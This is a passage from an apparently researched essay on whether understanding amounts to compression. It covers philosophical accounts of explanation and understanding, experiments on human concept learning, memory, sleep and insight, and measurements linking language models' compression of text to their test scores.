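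In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them. For example, the statement that people with two copies of the sickle-cell gene develop sickle-cell anaemia fits the template "organisms with two copies of A develop P", which also fits many other inherited traits. The best set of explanations draws as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. The patterns must also restrict which arguments fit them, because otherwise a single pattern that fitted every argument would explain everything. In terms of description length, such a pattern would be a very short model that left all the information in the blanks.

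The unification theory of explanation has trouble accounting for the direction of explanation. Given the sun's elevation, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Either way we have one fewer number to record, but the height explains the shadow and not the other way around. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* argues that Kitcher's version of the theory inherently can't account for this difference.

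The flagpole is just as much a problem for the compression view. A defender could reply that one flagpole is too little data, and that a model that derives heights from the builders' plans covers more cases than one that derives them from shadows, because it also works at night. But this reply assumes that causal models always give the shortest description in the end, which may be true of the world but doesn't follow from the definition of compression.

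### Wilkenfeld's definition

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld defines understanding as a form of compression. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description. This requires both a compact representation and the ability to derive information from it.

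Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logical proof to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he could not have continued. An experienced logician remembers the plan of the proof and the rules of the system, and reconstructs the rest.

Under Wilkenfeld's definition, memorising details doesn't count against understanding. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart but can also work out its entries by repeated addition, and so understands multiplication. A language model could likewise store a huge number of correlations and still understand its subject, as long as it also had a compact core from which it could generate them. Step 2 of the sceptical argument is more demanding because it requires the learner to drop the correlations.

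One objection is that only the word "useful" matters in the definition, and that understanding is just useful knowledge. Wilkenfeld replies that understanding lets people produce new information, and that it matters how much they can produce from how little. Someone who can construct whole new proofs from a mathematical theory understands it better than someone who can draw only one new consequence. That is a good reason to include compression in the definition. But the definition still needs usefulness, so it is weaker than Chaitin's dictum, in which only length matters.

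Suppose that 22 measurements follow a simple curve with some random error. A much more complicated curve that passes close to all of them may take fewer bits to describe than the simple curve plus a list of 22 errors. Wilkenfeld also concedes that, in this case, the complicated curve gives more understanding of those 22 measurements alone. The simple curve is better for understanding their place in the wider world, because it predicts new measurements more accurately.

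### Understanding as having a model

Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding and compression are connected but not the same. In their view, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, but a mechanic knows that circulating fluid cools the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block it, and so can predict which repair will work. Compression, which they call the "representational shadow" of understanding, follows from having such a model, because whatever the model predicts doesn't need to be recorded separately.

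Their disagreement with Wilkenfeld is smaller than it sounds, because their definition still requires the model to help compress data and counts understanding as deeper when the model is more compressed. The main difference is that, on their account, compressing the data does not show what someone has understood, even though understanding always makes some compression possible.

Requiring a model of dependencies also helps with the barometer. Barometer readings can shorten a record of storms, but someone who knew only the correlation couldn't tell whether forcing the needle down would bring on a storm. (*Compressing Graphs* combines the two ideas in another way, by proposing that the content of understanding takes the form of a compressible graph.)

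Queloz and Beckmann describe the learner's aim as finding the model M that minimises

L(D_future | M) + λ L(M)

This is the two-part description with future data instead of past data and a weight λ on the length of the model. A physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, while an ethnographer interested in the details of one culture may set it low. Learners don't have future data, so they have to use past data, and coincidences in it can mislead them.

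The two terms can vary separately, which gives four broad kinds of understanding:

| | Weak prediction | Strong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | Schematic: a historian's general account of how empires fall | Elegant: Newton's laws |
| Complex model | Nascent: Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions | Opaque: deep learning systems, large climate models |

Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the path from nascent to elegant understanding with the history of astronomy. Brahe recorded the planets' positions with unprecedented precision but could not predict them. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse around the sun, at speeds that follow simple rules. A few numbers for an orbit's size and shape, and some observed positions, are then enough to calculate where the planet will be. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explained why the planets move as Kepler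 had found, and they also covered moons, comets, tides and falling objects. Kepler's laws describe the planets well, but Newton's give a shorter total description once the data include these other phenomena.

Opaque understanding is accurate but too complicated for anyone to remember, state or teach. Queloz and Beckmann expect it in any system shaped mainly by pressure to predict accurately. They regard it as a kind of understanding, so on their account a sceptic can't dismiss language models just for being large and unwieldy. The work on epiplexity suggests a similar conclusion, since a large collection of regularities can be the best model available to a learner with limited computing power.

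### Zip files and shorthand

A zip program compresses a novel without understanding it, which seems to refute the claim that understanding is compression. Wilkenfeld responds to such cases by saying that the definition is about people. A computer might well encode a proof by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, but it would be extremely surprising if a person did. This response may save the definition, but it doesn't help with language models, because it leaves open whether a machine that compresses text understands anything.

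Queloz and Beckmann answer that the zip program does pick up real but shallow structure. It exploits repeated strings and differences in how often symbols occur, so it can crudely predict what comes next. Delétang and colleagues used an ordinary file compressor to generate new data, though the results were noisy. On this view, the program has some grasp of how strings recur but none of what the novel is about.

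Their other example is a stenographer who copies Brahe's tables in shorthand. The copy is much shorter than the original, but the stenographer has learned nothing about the planets. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the same data can be compressed using quite different structures. The stenographer uses regularities in the notation, while Kepler used regularities in the planets' motion.

The amount of compression reveals little about understanding, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a table has 1,000 entries for Mars, each a line of 30 characters that gives a date and a position along the zodiac to the nearest sixtieth of a degree. At 8 bits per character, a line takes 240 bits. Shorthand that reduces each line to 5 characters saves 200 bits per line, or 200,000 in all. The position is one of 21,600 possibilities, so it takes 14.4 bits. If Kepler's laws predict it to within two-sixtieths of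 a degree either way, only five possibilities remain, which take 2.3 bits. The laws therefore save about 12 bits per line, or 12,000 in all, which is less than a sixteenth of what the shorthand saves, even before subtracting the bits needed to state the laws and the orbits.

But shorthand can't reduce the 14.4 bits for the position. Only a model of how Mars moves, even a crude one, can do that. So the first and largest savings may come entirely from the notation, and only the last few bits may require knowledge of the subject, as with identifying the culprit in the murder mystery.

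### The Sheffer stroke

The stenographer's case suggests that a compression is valuable if it captures the subject itself. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used an example from logic to show that even this may not be enough. Ordinary logic has separate symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sheffer Stroke* describes a single symbol, written here as ↑ and meaning "not both", that can replace them all. In 1917 Jean Nicod used it to simplify the foundations of logic. (Queloz and Beckmann write that Nicod derived the entire system of *Principia Mathematica* from a single formula. That is too generous, because, as *On Nicod's reduction in the number of primitives of logic* explains, Nicod derived the six primitive propositions of its elementary logic from three postulates.)

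A smaller set of basic ideas doesn't always mean better understanding. Reasoning with only the stroke, for example, makes statements longer. "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), which takes seven symbols instead of three, not counting brackets. "A if and only if B" takes 23 symbols in the version that Queloz and Beckmann give, though it can be written with 11, as (A↑B)↑((A↑A)↑(B↑B)). Nesting makes the problem much worse because each side of an "or" has to be written twice, so a statement inside ten nested "or"s appears 1,024 times.

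Queloz and Beckmann reply that the stroke compresses poorly by the measure L(M) + L(D|M), because it shortens the list of basic symbols but lengthens every piece of reasoning that uses them. Adding a definition of "or" takes 11 symbols and saves four each time, so it shortens the total from the third use onward. The usual symbols therefore give better compression for someone who wants to reason, although discovering that one symbol is enough does advance the understanding of someone studying logic itself.

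Wilkenfeld similarly replies that most people could only memorise a system based on the stroke and could not use it to generate anything. Unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation, because Gottlob Frege's system used only the familiar ideas "not" and "if", yet the later systems of natural deduction, which have more rules, still seem to Wilkenfeld a step forward for understanding.

These replies succeed against Humphreys, but only by giving up the simplest form of the dictum. *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (Wolfram, 2018) describes how a computer produced a single axiom for logic in January 2000, after Wolfram had shown that nothing simpler was possible. If shorter always meant better understood, this axiom would be the best possible understanding of logic. But its length does not measure the work needed to prove anything from it, which Chaitin's theory deliberately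 leaves out.

### Practical wisdom

Some understanding seems impossible to reduce to principles. Aristotle held that a person with practical wisdom judges each situation well without applying explicit rules, and people make similar claims about master craftsmen and experienced judges. If these people have understanding but no compressed model, compression is not necessary for understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann answer that people can have a mental model without being able to put it into words. A chess grandmaster's feel for positions shows in their play even when they can't explain it. Wise people recognise which features of a dilemma matter and anticipate what would help, without storing every detail of every dilemma they have met. Their judgement carries over to new cases, and Queloz and Beckmann take this as evidence that such understanding involves compression.

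That inference is weak. The Occam bound does not rule out long hypotheses that generalise. A judge could remember thousands of cases in detail and decide each new one by comparing it with the most similar old ones. The judge would need a good sense of which similarities matter, and that sense might be a compact model or a very complicated one. Nobody can measure its length by watching the judge, so this example neither refutes the compression view nor gives it much support.

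If people can understand things they can't put into words, a language model's failure to state the principle behind its answers doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding.

### What a language model compresses

Language models compress text, so the important question is which structure they use to do it. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish superficial patterns in the wording, the grammar of the language, and the relations in the world that the text describes.

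All three often lead to the same prediction. Suppose a text reads "Venus was bright in the west after" and the next word is "sunset". A program that only counted which words follow each other might predict it, because "after sunset" is a common phrase. Grammar suggests that a noun is likely. A model of the solar system would also give "sunset", because Venus never appears far from the sun. Only an unusual question, such as whether Venus will be visible on a particular evening that nobody has written about, would show whether the system can work out where the planets are.

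A model that had learned only linguistic structure might still understand something. The Sheffer stroke shows that finding structure in a system of symbols can be an achievement, and Queloz and Beckmann regard a grasp of English grammar as far deeper than a table of word frequencies. So a language model could understand English well but astronomy poorly, or understand only some parts of astronomy well. A yes-or-no answer about whether it "understands" would hide these differences.

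We usually test what someone understands by asking them to explain the principle, solve a hard problem or say what would happen if something were different. Queloz and Beckmann add that mistakes are informative, because people with a simplified model go wrong where the simplification fails, while people without a model go wrong erratically. These signs are reliable for people because a person can't easily fake all of them.

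Some tests of understanding are less reliable for a language model. A model trained on thousands of explanations of Kepler's laws can produce another without being able to use the laws, just as a big enough table of stored answers could pass any fixed exam. Memorized answers are less useful for new problems and altered conditions, which is one reason researchers have trained networks on orbits to test whether they learn Newton's law of gravitation.

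### Why human understanding is so compact

Queloz and Beckmann also suggest why people value short principles so highly. Limited memory is part of the reason, but a person can remember far more than three laws of planetary motion. They think the other reason is social. People constantly have to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. Checking someone's past record takes time, and the record may include only easy cases, whereas asking for an explanation is quick. Someone who can state a few clear principles can therefore earn trust and teach more easily. People come to admire this kind of understanding, so they also aim for it in their own thinking.

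If this is right, compactness is largely a feature of human communication, and there is no reason to require it of every intelligent system. Step 1 of the sceptical argument would then be wrong, because it defines intelligence partly by a requirement of human social life.

The explanation is plausible, but Queloz and Beckmann argue for it without testing it. They also partly accept a rival explanation, that a learner with little data needs a simple model to avoid mistaking coincidences for patterns. Wilkenfeld considers this a larger benefit of compression than saving memory. An astronomer who lived alone and never taught anyone would benefit just as much.

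If people have compact models because they have to teach, we can infer little about a language model's intelligence from its lack of them. If people instead have them because they learn from so little data, compactness is a sign of efficient learning, which some authors regard as the essence of intelligence. A language model trained on trillions of tokens could do without compact models for most purposes, but the sceptic could reply that it needed so many tokens because it is bad at finding compact models.

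People's explanations can also be simpler than the knowledge behind them. A doctor may explain a diagnosis in two sentences after relying on memories of hundreds of patients. The need to earn trust would then produce short explanations while leaving the doctor's own model large and untidy. Queloz and Beckmann's argument requires the stronger claim that social pressure changes the model itself. Researchers could test this by telling some learners in advance that they will have to teach a task, then checking whether they form simpler models of it than learners who work only for themselves. The comparison would include questions that the learners never have to explain.

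The social explanation is harder to accept in full under their own definition, by which a more compressed model is a deeper understanding, other things being equal. If compactness mattered only for showing and teaching, a compact model would be easier to share than an equally accurate opaque one, but it would not be a deeper understanding.

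## Experiments on how people simplify, forget and gain insight

Experiments can check step 3 of the sceptical argument, the claim that people reach a small model through insight and pruning.

### Redundancy in the senses

*Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (Barlow, 1961) proposed that compression starts long before conscious thought. It suggested that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to make them less redundant while losing little information. Similarly, newspapers don't report that the sun set yesterday. Barlow thought that science follows the same principle, and cited Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson, who held that concepts and laws of nature serve an "economy of thought".

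Barlow's simplest example has two nerve fibres, A and B, that usually fire together. Suppose that out of 1,000 brief intervals, both fire in 80, A fires alone in 19, B fires alone in 1, and neither fires in the other 900. Together the fibres send 180 impulses. A relay could pass on B's signal unchanged and replace A's with a signal that fires only when A and B differ. This would take 101 impulses, 81 for B's signal and 20 for the new one. The brain can still work out what A did, because A matches B except when the new signal fires.

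The relay subtracts what B predicts about A, which removes a redundant correlation, in the sense of step 2, from its messages. It can do this only because its wiring reflects how often A and B fire together, so the system as a whole still holds the correlation. Barlow describes such a code as a store of these frequencies, and so as a model of the environment.

Forty years later, Barlow concluded in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) that the original theory had overemphasised compression. The two optic nerves together have just over two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons. The cortex can't have more information about a scene than the nerves deliver, so its representation is probably more redundant than theirs.

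Barlow also argued that a compressed code would make learning harder. To learn that a certain sight predicts danger, an animal has to keep track of how often that sight occurs. Ten on-or-off neurons can give each of 1,024 sights its own pattern, but each neuron is active in about half of the patterns, so no neuron keeps a separate count for any one sight. In a simple model that Barlow analysed with a colleague, counting 1,024 sights reliably would take roughly 1,024 neurons. In Barlow's revised view, what matters is "knowledge and recognition of the redundancy, not its reduction". This fits step 2 poorly, because such a brain looks for correlations and makes them explicit.

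### Simple concepts are easier to learn

Psychologists have also tested whether people look for short descriptions when they learn a concept. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible objects, and there are six basically different ways to pick four of them to form a category. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins found in 1961 that people learn some of these categories much more easily than others. The easiest depends on one feature, such as "shaded". The next easiest depends on whether two features match. Three more are harder and about equally difficult, and the hardest contains the objects with an even number of the three features.

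In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman proposed that a concept's difficulty is the length of its shortest logical formula. The formula can use only "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of feature mentions, counting repeats. Listing a concept's four members one by one always takes 12 mentions. Feldman's shortest formulas for the six concepts, from easiest to hardest, take 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10.

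The match is less exact than it looks, because two of the formulas can be shortened. Feldman used approximate methods to find them, since no practical method is guaranteed to find the shortest formula. One of the concepts listed at 6 can be written as "not a and not c, or not b and c", which takes only 4 mentions. That ties it with the second-easiest concept, although people find it harder. Another concept can be written with 5 mentions. The easiest and hardest concepts keep their places.

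Feldman also ran new experiments on 41 kinds of concept with three or four features. He showed 215 participants drawings of amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. Members of an invented species were in the upper half of the screen and non-members in the lower half. After 10 to 20 seconds, participants saw the amoebas one at a time and judged whether each belonged to the species. They made more mistakes on concepts with longer formulas. If they had only memorised the members, they would have found all the concepts in a family equally hard, because each had the same number of members. They must therefore have used the structure of the concepts.

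People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas counted as the species, even though swapping members and non-members doesn't change the formula's length. Formula length and this effect together explained about half of the variation in performance, and Feldman suspected that unknown strategies explained much of the rest.

The results also depend on the choice of language, as Kolmogorov complexity does. The even-number concept takes 10 mentions in Feldman's language, but only 3 in a language with a symbol for "one or the other but not both". If people thought in that language, this concept would no longer be the hardest. So the experiments support two claims taken together, that people prefer short descriptions and that their mental language uses something like "and", "or" and "not".

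In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) found that two-part description length also gave a good account of how well people learned a wide range of two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called Feldman's result important but pointed out that logical concepts are a narrow domain. Everyday categories such as "bird" or "furniture" rarely have exact definitions, so researchers score them with other information-theoretic measures.

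### Memory for sequences

In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea with sequences of two tones, A and B. They designed a small programming language with instructions to stay on the same tone, switch to the other, or repeat a group of instructions a given number of times. AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB have equally long programs in this language, because doubling the sequence only changes a repeat count. If people store something like the program, the two sequences should be about equally hard to remember.

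Participants heard a sequence several times and then listened for occasional wrong tones in further repetitions. For ten sequences of 16 tones, program length correlated at 0.94 with people's ratings of how complex the sequences were, and at 0.98 with how badly they spotted wrong tones. They spotted only 41% of the wrong tones in the most complex sequences.

A listener might also notice a wrong tone just because A rarely follows B in that sequence. The researchers therefore calculated how surprising each wrong tone was from how often each tone had followed the other, and estimated the effects of surprise and program length together. They measured performance with a score in milliseconds that combines response time and errors.

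| Tones in sequence | Change in score per extra unit of program length | Separate effect of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52 ms worse | Not detected |
| 12 | 24 ms worse | Small |
| 8 | 11 ms worse | Clear |
| 6 | 1 ms worse (could be chance) | Clear |

People can hold six tones in mind as they are, so they have little reason to compress them, but at 16 tones they have to find a pattern. The fit was also looser for 12 tones, with a correlation of about 0.6, partly because listeners found ABBAABABBAAB much harder than expected from its program length. Surprise did have an effect at 16 tones when Planton and colleagues excluded wrong tones that produced a transition never heard in the original sequence.

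These experiments are the best support for step 3, because they show people using rules that go beyond the statistics of neighbouring tones. But the same listeners also used those statistics, which are the kind of raw correlation that language models supposedly accumulate.

Compression can even depend on learning more correlations. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes an experiment by Timothy Brady and colleagues in which people briefly saw eight colours arranged in four pairs. Some pairs appeared more often than others, and people remembered the colours in those pairs better. They also seemed able to hold more colours in mind as the experiment went on. They were saving space in short-term memory by storing facts about which colours go together.

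### Sleep and the hidden rule

All of this can happen without insight, which is a sudden change in how a person represents a problem. Researchers often study insight in the lab using tasks with a hidden shortcut, so they can see when someone finds it.

In the best-known study, which Ullrich Wagner and colleagues published in 2004, people worked through strings of eight digits, each a 1, 4 or 9. They combined the first two digits, then combined each answer with the next digit. Two equal digits gave the same digit, and two different digits gave the third one. The string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, for example, produces the answers 1 9 1 4 4 1 9. The last three answers always mirrored the three before them, so the second answer always matched the final one. Anyone who noticed this could stop after two steps instead of seven.

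*Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013), a review that Wagner co-wrote, gives the details. Participants did 90 strings and then, after a break, up to 300 more. Of the 22 who slept through an eight-hour break at night, 13 found the shortcut. Two other groups of 22 stayed awake for eight hours, one by day and one by night, and only 5 people in each found it. To check whether the time of day mattered, two further groups of 20 worked without a long break, one in the evening and one in the morning, and 5 people in each found it.

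Even if the effect of sleep is real, these results fit poorly with step 3. Most people in this experiment never noticed the rule, including about three-quarters of those who hadn't slept between sessions, who did hundreds of strings the long way. The shortcut also helped participants mainly by saving them five steps, rather than by shortening the description of the answers. The mirror rule does shorten that description, since the first four answers determine the last three.

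The effect of sleep has been hard to repeat. In *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* (2023), four people (18%) found the rule after a silent night's sleep and nobody did after staying awake. That difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09, even in a one-tailed test). The 18% is also a lower rate than Wagner's team found in people who stayed awake.

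Studies of short naps contradict each other. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (2021), Lacaux and colleagues used a similar number task. Of the people who reached only N1, the lightest stage of sleep, while resting, 83% found the rule, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who reached the deeper stage N2. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues tried to repeat this result with a different task and registered their prediction in advance. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments* (2025), they reported nearly the opposite, that N2 sleep made insight more likely.

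In the task, people pressed one of two keys in response to a cloud of moving dots. At first only the direction of movement determined the correct key, and in the noisiest clouds the direction was almost impossible to see. After 350 trials, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the correct key, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. After 50 more trials, participants had a 20-minute chance to nap, and then went on with the task. Of the 28 people who reached N2 sleep, 24 (86%) found the colour rule, as did 14 of the 22 who reached only N1 (64%) and 10 of the 18 who stayed awake (56%).

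The gap between N2 and staying awake could arise by chance about 4 times in 100, and the gap between N2 and N1 was less certain. The researchers couldn't assign people to sleep stages at random, so those who slept more deeply may have differed in other ways. Löwe and colleagues mention further studies that found no benefit from sleep, including one that used classic insight puzzles and magic tricks. Sleep may help people find some hidden rules, but nobody has established which stage matters or how general the effect is.

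It's also unclear what happens before the moment of insight. In another experiment that Verleger and colleagues describe, 6 of 26 people found the shortcut, and they had already become faster at the predictable answers before they began to use it. This suggests that they had been learning the rule gradually. Lacaux and colleagues found no sign of such gradual learning in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*. In their experiment, insight came on average about 94 trials after the rest, so people hadn't simply woken up with the answer.

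### Sudden jumps in small networks

Insight may not need a special mechanism if learning can build up unnoticed and then appear all at once. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* by giving an earlier version of the dot task to 99 people and a simplified version to 99 tiny neural networks.

Each network had one input for motion (x_m) and one for colour (x_c). It multiplied each input by a weight w and a gate g, added the results, and chose a key according to whether the total was positive or negative:

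total = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c

Training reduced the following loss a little after every trial, by the same gradual method that trains language models:

½ (total − correct answer)² + λ (|g_m| + |g_c|)

The second term is a form of regularisation, a penalty on large values, and it pushes the gate of a useless input towards zero. The researchers also added random noise to the total and to every adjustment of the weights and gates.

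A switch counted as sudden if performance rose more steeply than it ever did in a comparison group for which colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people and 46 of the 99 networks switched suddenly to using colour. On average, these people switched 130 trials after colour became useful and these networks switched after 175 trials, but the timing varied widely in both groups.

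According to the equations, whether a network switches depends on its colour weight when colour becomes useful. Until then, the penalty holds the colour gate near zero, so the colour weight has no effect on the network's choices and can drift with the noise. Once colour is useful, each error pushes the gate open with a force equal to the colour signal times the colour weight times the error, while the penalty pulls it shut with a force of λ, which was 0.07. If the colour signal is 0.22, its average strength in the simulations, and the error is 0.5, a colour weight that has drifted to 1.2 gives a push of 0.13, which opens the gate, while a weight of 0.4 gives a push of only 0.04, which doesn't. As the gate opens, errors also change the weight faster, which opens the gate faster still, so the network's behaviour changes abruptly.

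Those two weights are averages from Löwe and colleagues' networks, 1.2 in those that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in those that did not. When they gave a new set of networks the larger weights in advance, the share that switched suddenly rose from 46% to 71%. No networks switched suddenly without noise in the adjustments. Löwe and colleagues call the hidden weights "silent knowledge", though they start as accumulated random noise.

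This shows that systems that learn gradually can make sudden, delayed and unprompted jumps in performance, so such jumps in people don't prove that people have an ability trained networks lack. Much larger networks sometimes show a delayed jump too, when they begin to generalise long after fitting their training examples.

The result is less informative about insight as a change in representation, because the networks received colour as a ready-made input and only had to start using it. Someone who discovers that a string of answers is a mirror image has to come up with the idea of a mirror. Networks with a milder regularisation penalty, or none, found the colour rule sooner and did better on the task overall, but they were less like people because nearly all of them switched, and at about the same time. Networks with a layer of 48 units between input and output produced sudden switches less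 often, in 18% of cases, and the researchers leave open whether the mechanism works in large systems.

### Being told the rule

People often get a compact model from someone else's explanation, without insight or pruning. In 2024 Hristos Courellis and colleagues reported recordings from single neurons in patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients learned by trial and error which button to press for each of several pictures. From time to time, without warning, all the correct answers reversed. Someone who understands this can tell from one mistake that every other answer has changed too.

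When patients could make this inference, neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, represented the hidden state of the task separately from the picture on the screen. This separation lets a lesson learned from one picture carry over to the others. Some patients worked out the task's structure by trial and error, but others began to make the inference only after the experimenters explained the structure between sessions. A few minutes of spoken instruction gave these patients a representation similar in structure to that of the first group.

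Step 3 leaves out learning a model by being told it, which is how most people come to know Newton's laws or the rules of chess. A few words can replace a long series of trials because the listener already has concepts such as "reversed". So a person's compact model of a task may be weak evidence of how well that person compresses experience, since someone else may have done the compressing.

The brain can form abstract representations like these without discarding everything about particular cases. According to a conference abstract in the proceedings of the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), if neurons represented a concept by discarding all other information about the examples, they could represent only one concept at a time. In recordings from monkeys learning a series of rule reversals, neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal areas represented several abstract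 variables at once.

### Pruning synapses and memories

"Pruning" can refer to at least three processes in the brain, and the evidence that they help people to generalise is different for each.

The brain loses synapses, the connections between neurons, as it develops. Counts in human brain tissue, beginning with Peter Huttenlocher's in the 1970s, show that young children have far more synapses in the cortex than adults do. The loss is well established, but the idea that it produces simpler and more general knowledge is a conjecture. Children's speech gives some reason to doubt that the loss has to come before generalisation. A three-year-old who says "goed" has already found a general rule for the past tense, at an age when synapses are still plentiful.

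Sleep may weaken synapses without removing them. According to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis of Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, learning strengthens synapses during the day, and sleep scales them back down. Löwe and colleagues suggest that this might work like regularisation in an artificial neural network and give people a "cleaner slate" after a nap. As indirect evidence, they measured how steeply the power of the brain's electrical activity fell at higher frequencies, since other research links a steeper fall to weaker excitation. People with a steeper fall were more likely to find the colour rule, and this measure predicted insight better than sleep stages did. But the analysis was exploratory, and the measure also tracks how deeply someone is asleep. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether synapses weaken at all during non-REM sleep, the kind their participants had.

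Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that forgetting is useful in its own right. *The importance of forgetting* summarises their proposal that forgetting removes outdated information and leaves people with a general idea instead of details that would mislead them in new situations. It also describes the parallel with two methods that help neural networks generalise. "Optimal brain damage" sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, and dropout switches off random neurons during training. The parallel with dropout is loose, because the finished network uses all its neurons.

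The success of these methods shows that removing detail can help a network generalise, but not that human forgetting serves this purpose. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* lists forgetting as only one of several possible mechanisms. People might instead compare memories, find a recurring feature and strengthen their knowledge of it. Forgetting the examples too early would then do harm, because there would be nothing left to compare.

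There is some evidence that people's memories drift towards the gist of what they have learned. In experiments described in *Sleep smart*, people studied lists of words that all related to a word that wasn't on the list. Those who slept afterwards were more likely to falsely remember seeing the missing word. This is lossy compression, since they kept the general meaning but not an accurate memory of the words. The experiments don't show that losing the details made people better at extracting the meaning.

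### Memory for individual examples

People also keep many details. In 2008, Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people pictures of 2,500 objects over about five and a half hours, then showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen. Even when both pictures showed the same kind of object, or one object in two different states, people chose correctly nearly nine times out of ten. People were trying to remember the pictures, so the experiment shows what they can store, not what they store by default. Still, the capacity is far larger than one would expect from an account based on pruning.

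People may also use stored examples to apply concepts. In exemplar theories, someone who sees an unfamiliar animal compares it with remembered animals and puts it in the category whose remembered members are most like it, without needing a rule or a summary. In *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* (2003), Feldman complained that most theories of concept learning were of this type and avoided abstraction altogether.

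Feldman's experiments rule out the crudest version of this theory, in which people memorise a list and look things up, but not comparison by similarity. If the members of a species are all shaded, for example, a learner who pays attention to shading will find them alike, and the concept will be easy even without a rule. Simulations, including some that work with stored examples, had already reproduced the order of difficulty of Shepard's six concepts, although Feldman objected that they needed many adjustable settings.

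The two kinds of learning can work together. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (2023) describes simulations in which a "notebook" stores examples exactly and a "student" network learns from them gradually. The notebook recalled its examples well but predicted new cases poorly. It was useful because it replayed the examples to the student. A system like this needs to keep its examples at least until it has learned from them, and perhaps longer in case what it first learned turns out to be wrong.

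Other theories hold that people learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions to it. An English speaker knows that most verbs take "-ed" in the past tense and also remembers "went" and "brought". Listing the exceptions keeps the two-part description short, because a rule that covered every irregular verb would take more bits than the list. So people can remember a lot of detail and still be compressing their experience, as a language model can.

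## Measurements across many language models

Psychologists have to infer how far people compress their experience from the way people behave. Researchers can directly calculate the code length a language model gives a text. They have used these lengths to check whether better compressors also do better on tests, which bears on step 1 of the sceptical argument. They have also compared the categories inside models with the ones people use, which bears on steps 3 and 4.

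### A text model that compresses pictures

In 2023 Delétang and colleagues used language models to compress images and audio. One of the models was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained mainly on text. They fed it patches of greyscale photographs and clips of recorded speech as strings of bytes, and compressed them by combining its predictions with arithmetic coding. This reduced the pictures to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. The speech shrank to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

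Chinchilla had seen little or no data of this sort in training, so it presumably found the regularities in each patch or clip as it processed them. Stored correlations between words would have helped little. This is some evidence against at least the simplest form of step 4.

As with Llama 2 on Wikipedia, these percentages leave out the size of the model. Each test set was one gigabyte, and Chinchilla's weights are 140 gigabytes. With the weights included, the compressed pictures would be about 240 times as large as the PNG files.

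### Bits per character and test scores

Language models compress text far better than ordinary file compressors. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports that gzip, a common file compressor, compresses Wikipedia to 2.58 bits per byte (roughly one character), while a compressor built on a fairly small language model compresses it to 0.85. On a harder mixture of texts, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 reach 0.54 and 0.55 bits per byte.

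In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared such figures with test scores for 31 models from many organisations. The scores came from 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, the researchers collected roughly 100 million characters or more of matching text from web pages, GitHub code or mathematics papers. They chose the newest text available so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured compression in bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently.

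Models that compressed better, needing fewer bits, had higher average scores, and the relation was close to a straight line. The correlation between bits and scores was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. The overall scores differed from the line by about 3 percentage points, which is as much as rewording the prompts can change a score.

This result depends on which models and texts were compared. Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models, before companies had tuned them to answer users. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the calculation for mathematics because the models' training data had apparently included some of the benchmark problems, and the models scored higher than their compression predicted. The correlation was also much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages rather than mathematical texts. So they mostly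 found a link between predicting a subject's texts and passing tests in that subject, which is narrower than a link between compression and general intelligence.

It also matters that the text was new. Badger and Neligeorge prove that a model generalises worse if training pushes its loss below the unpredictability of the training data. For example, a fair coin toss takes 1 bit to record, so a model that records the tosses in its training data in half a bit each has memorised some of them. Memorising them improves its compression of the training data but doesn't help it predict new tosses.

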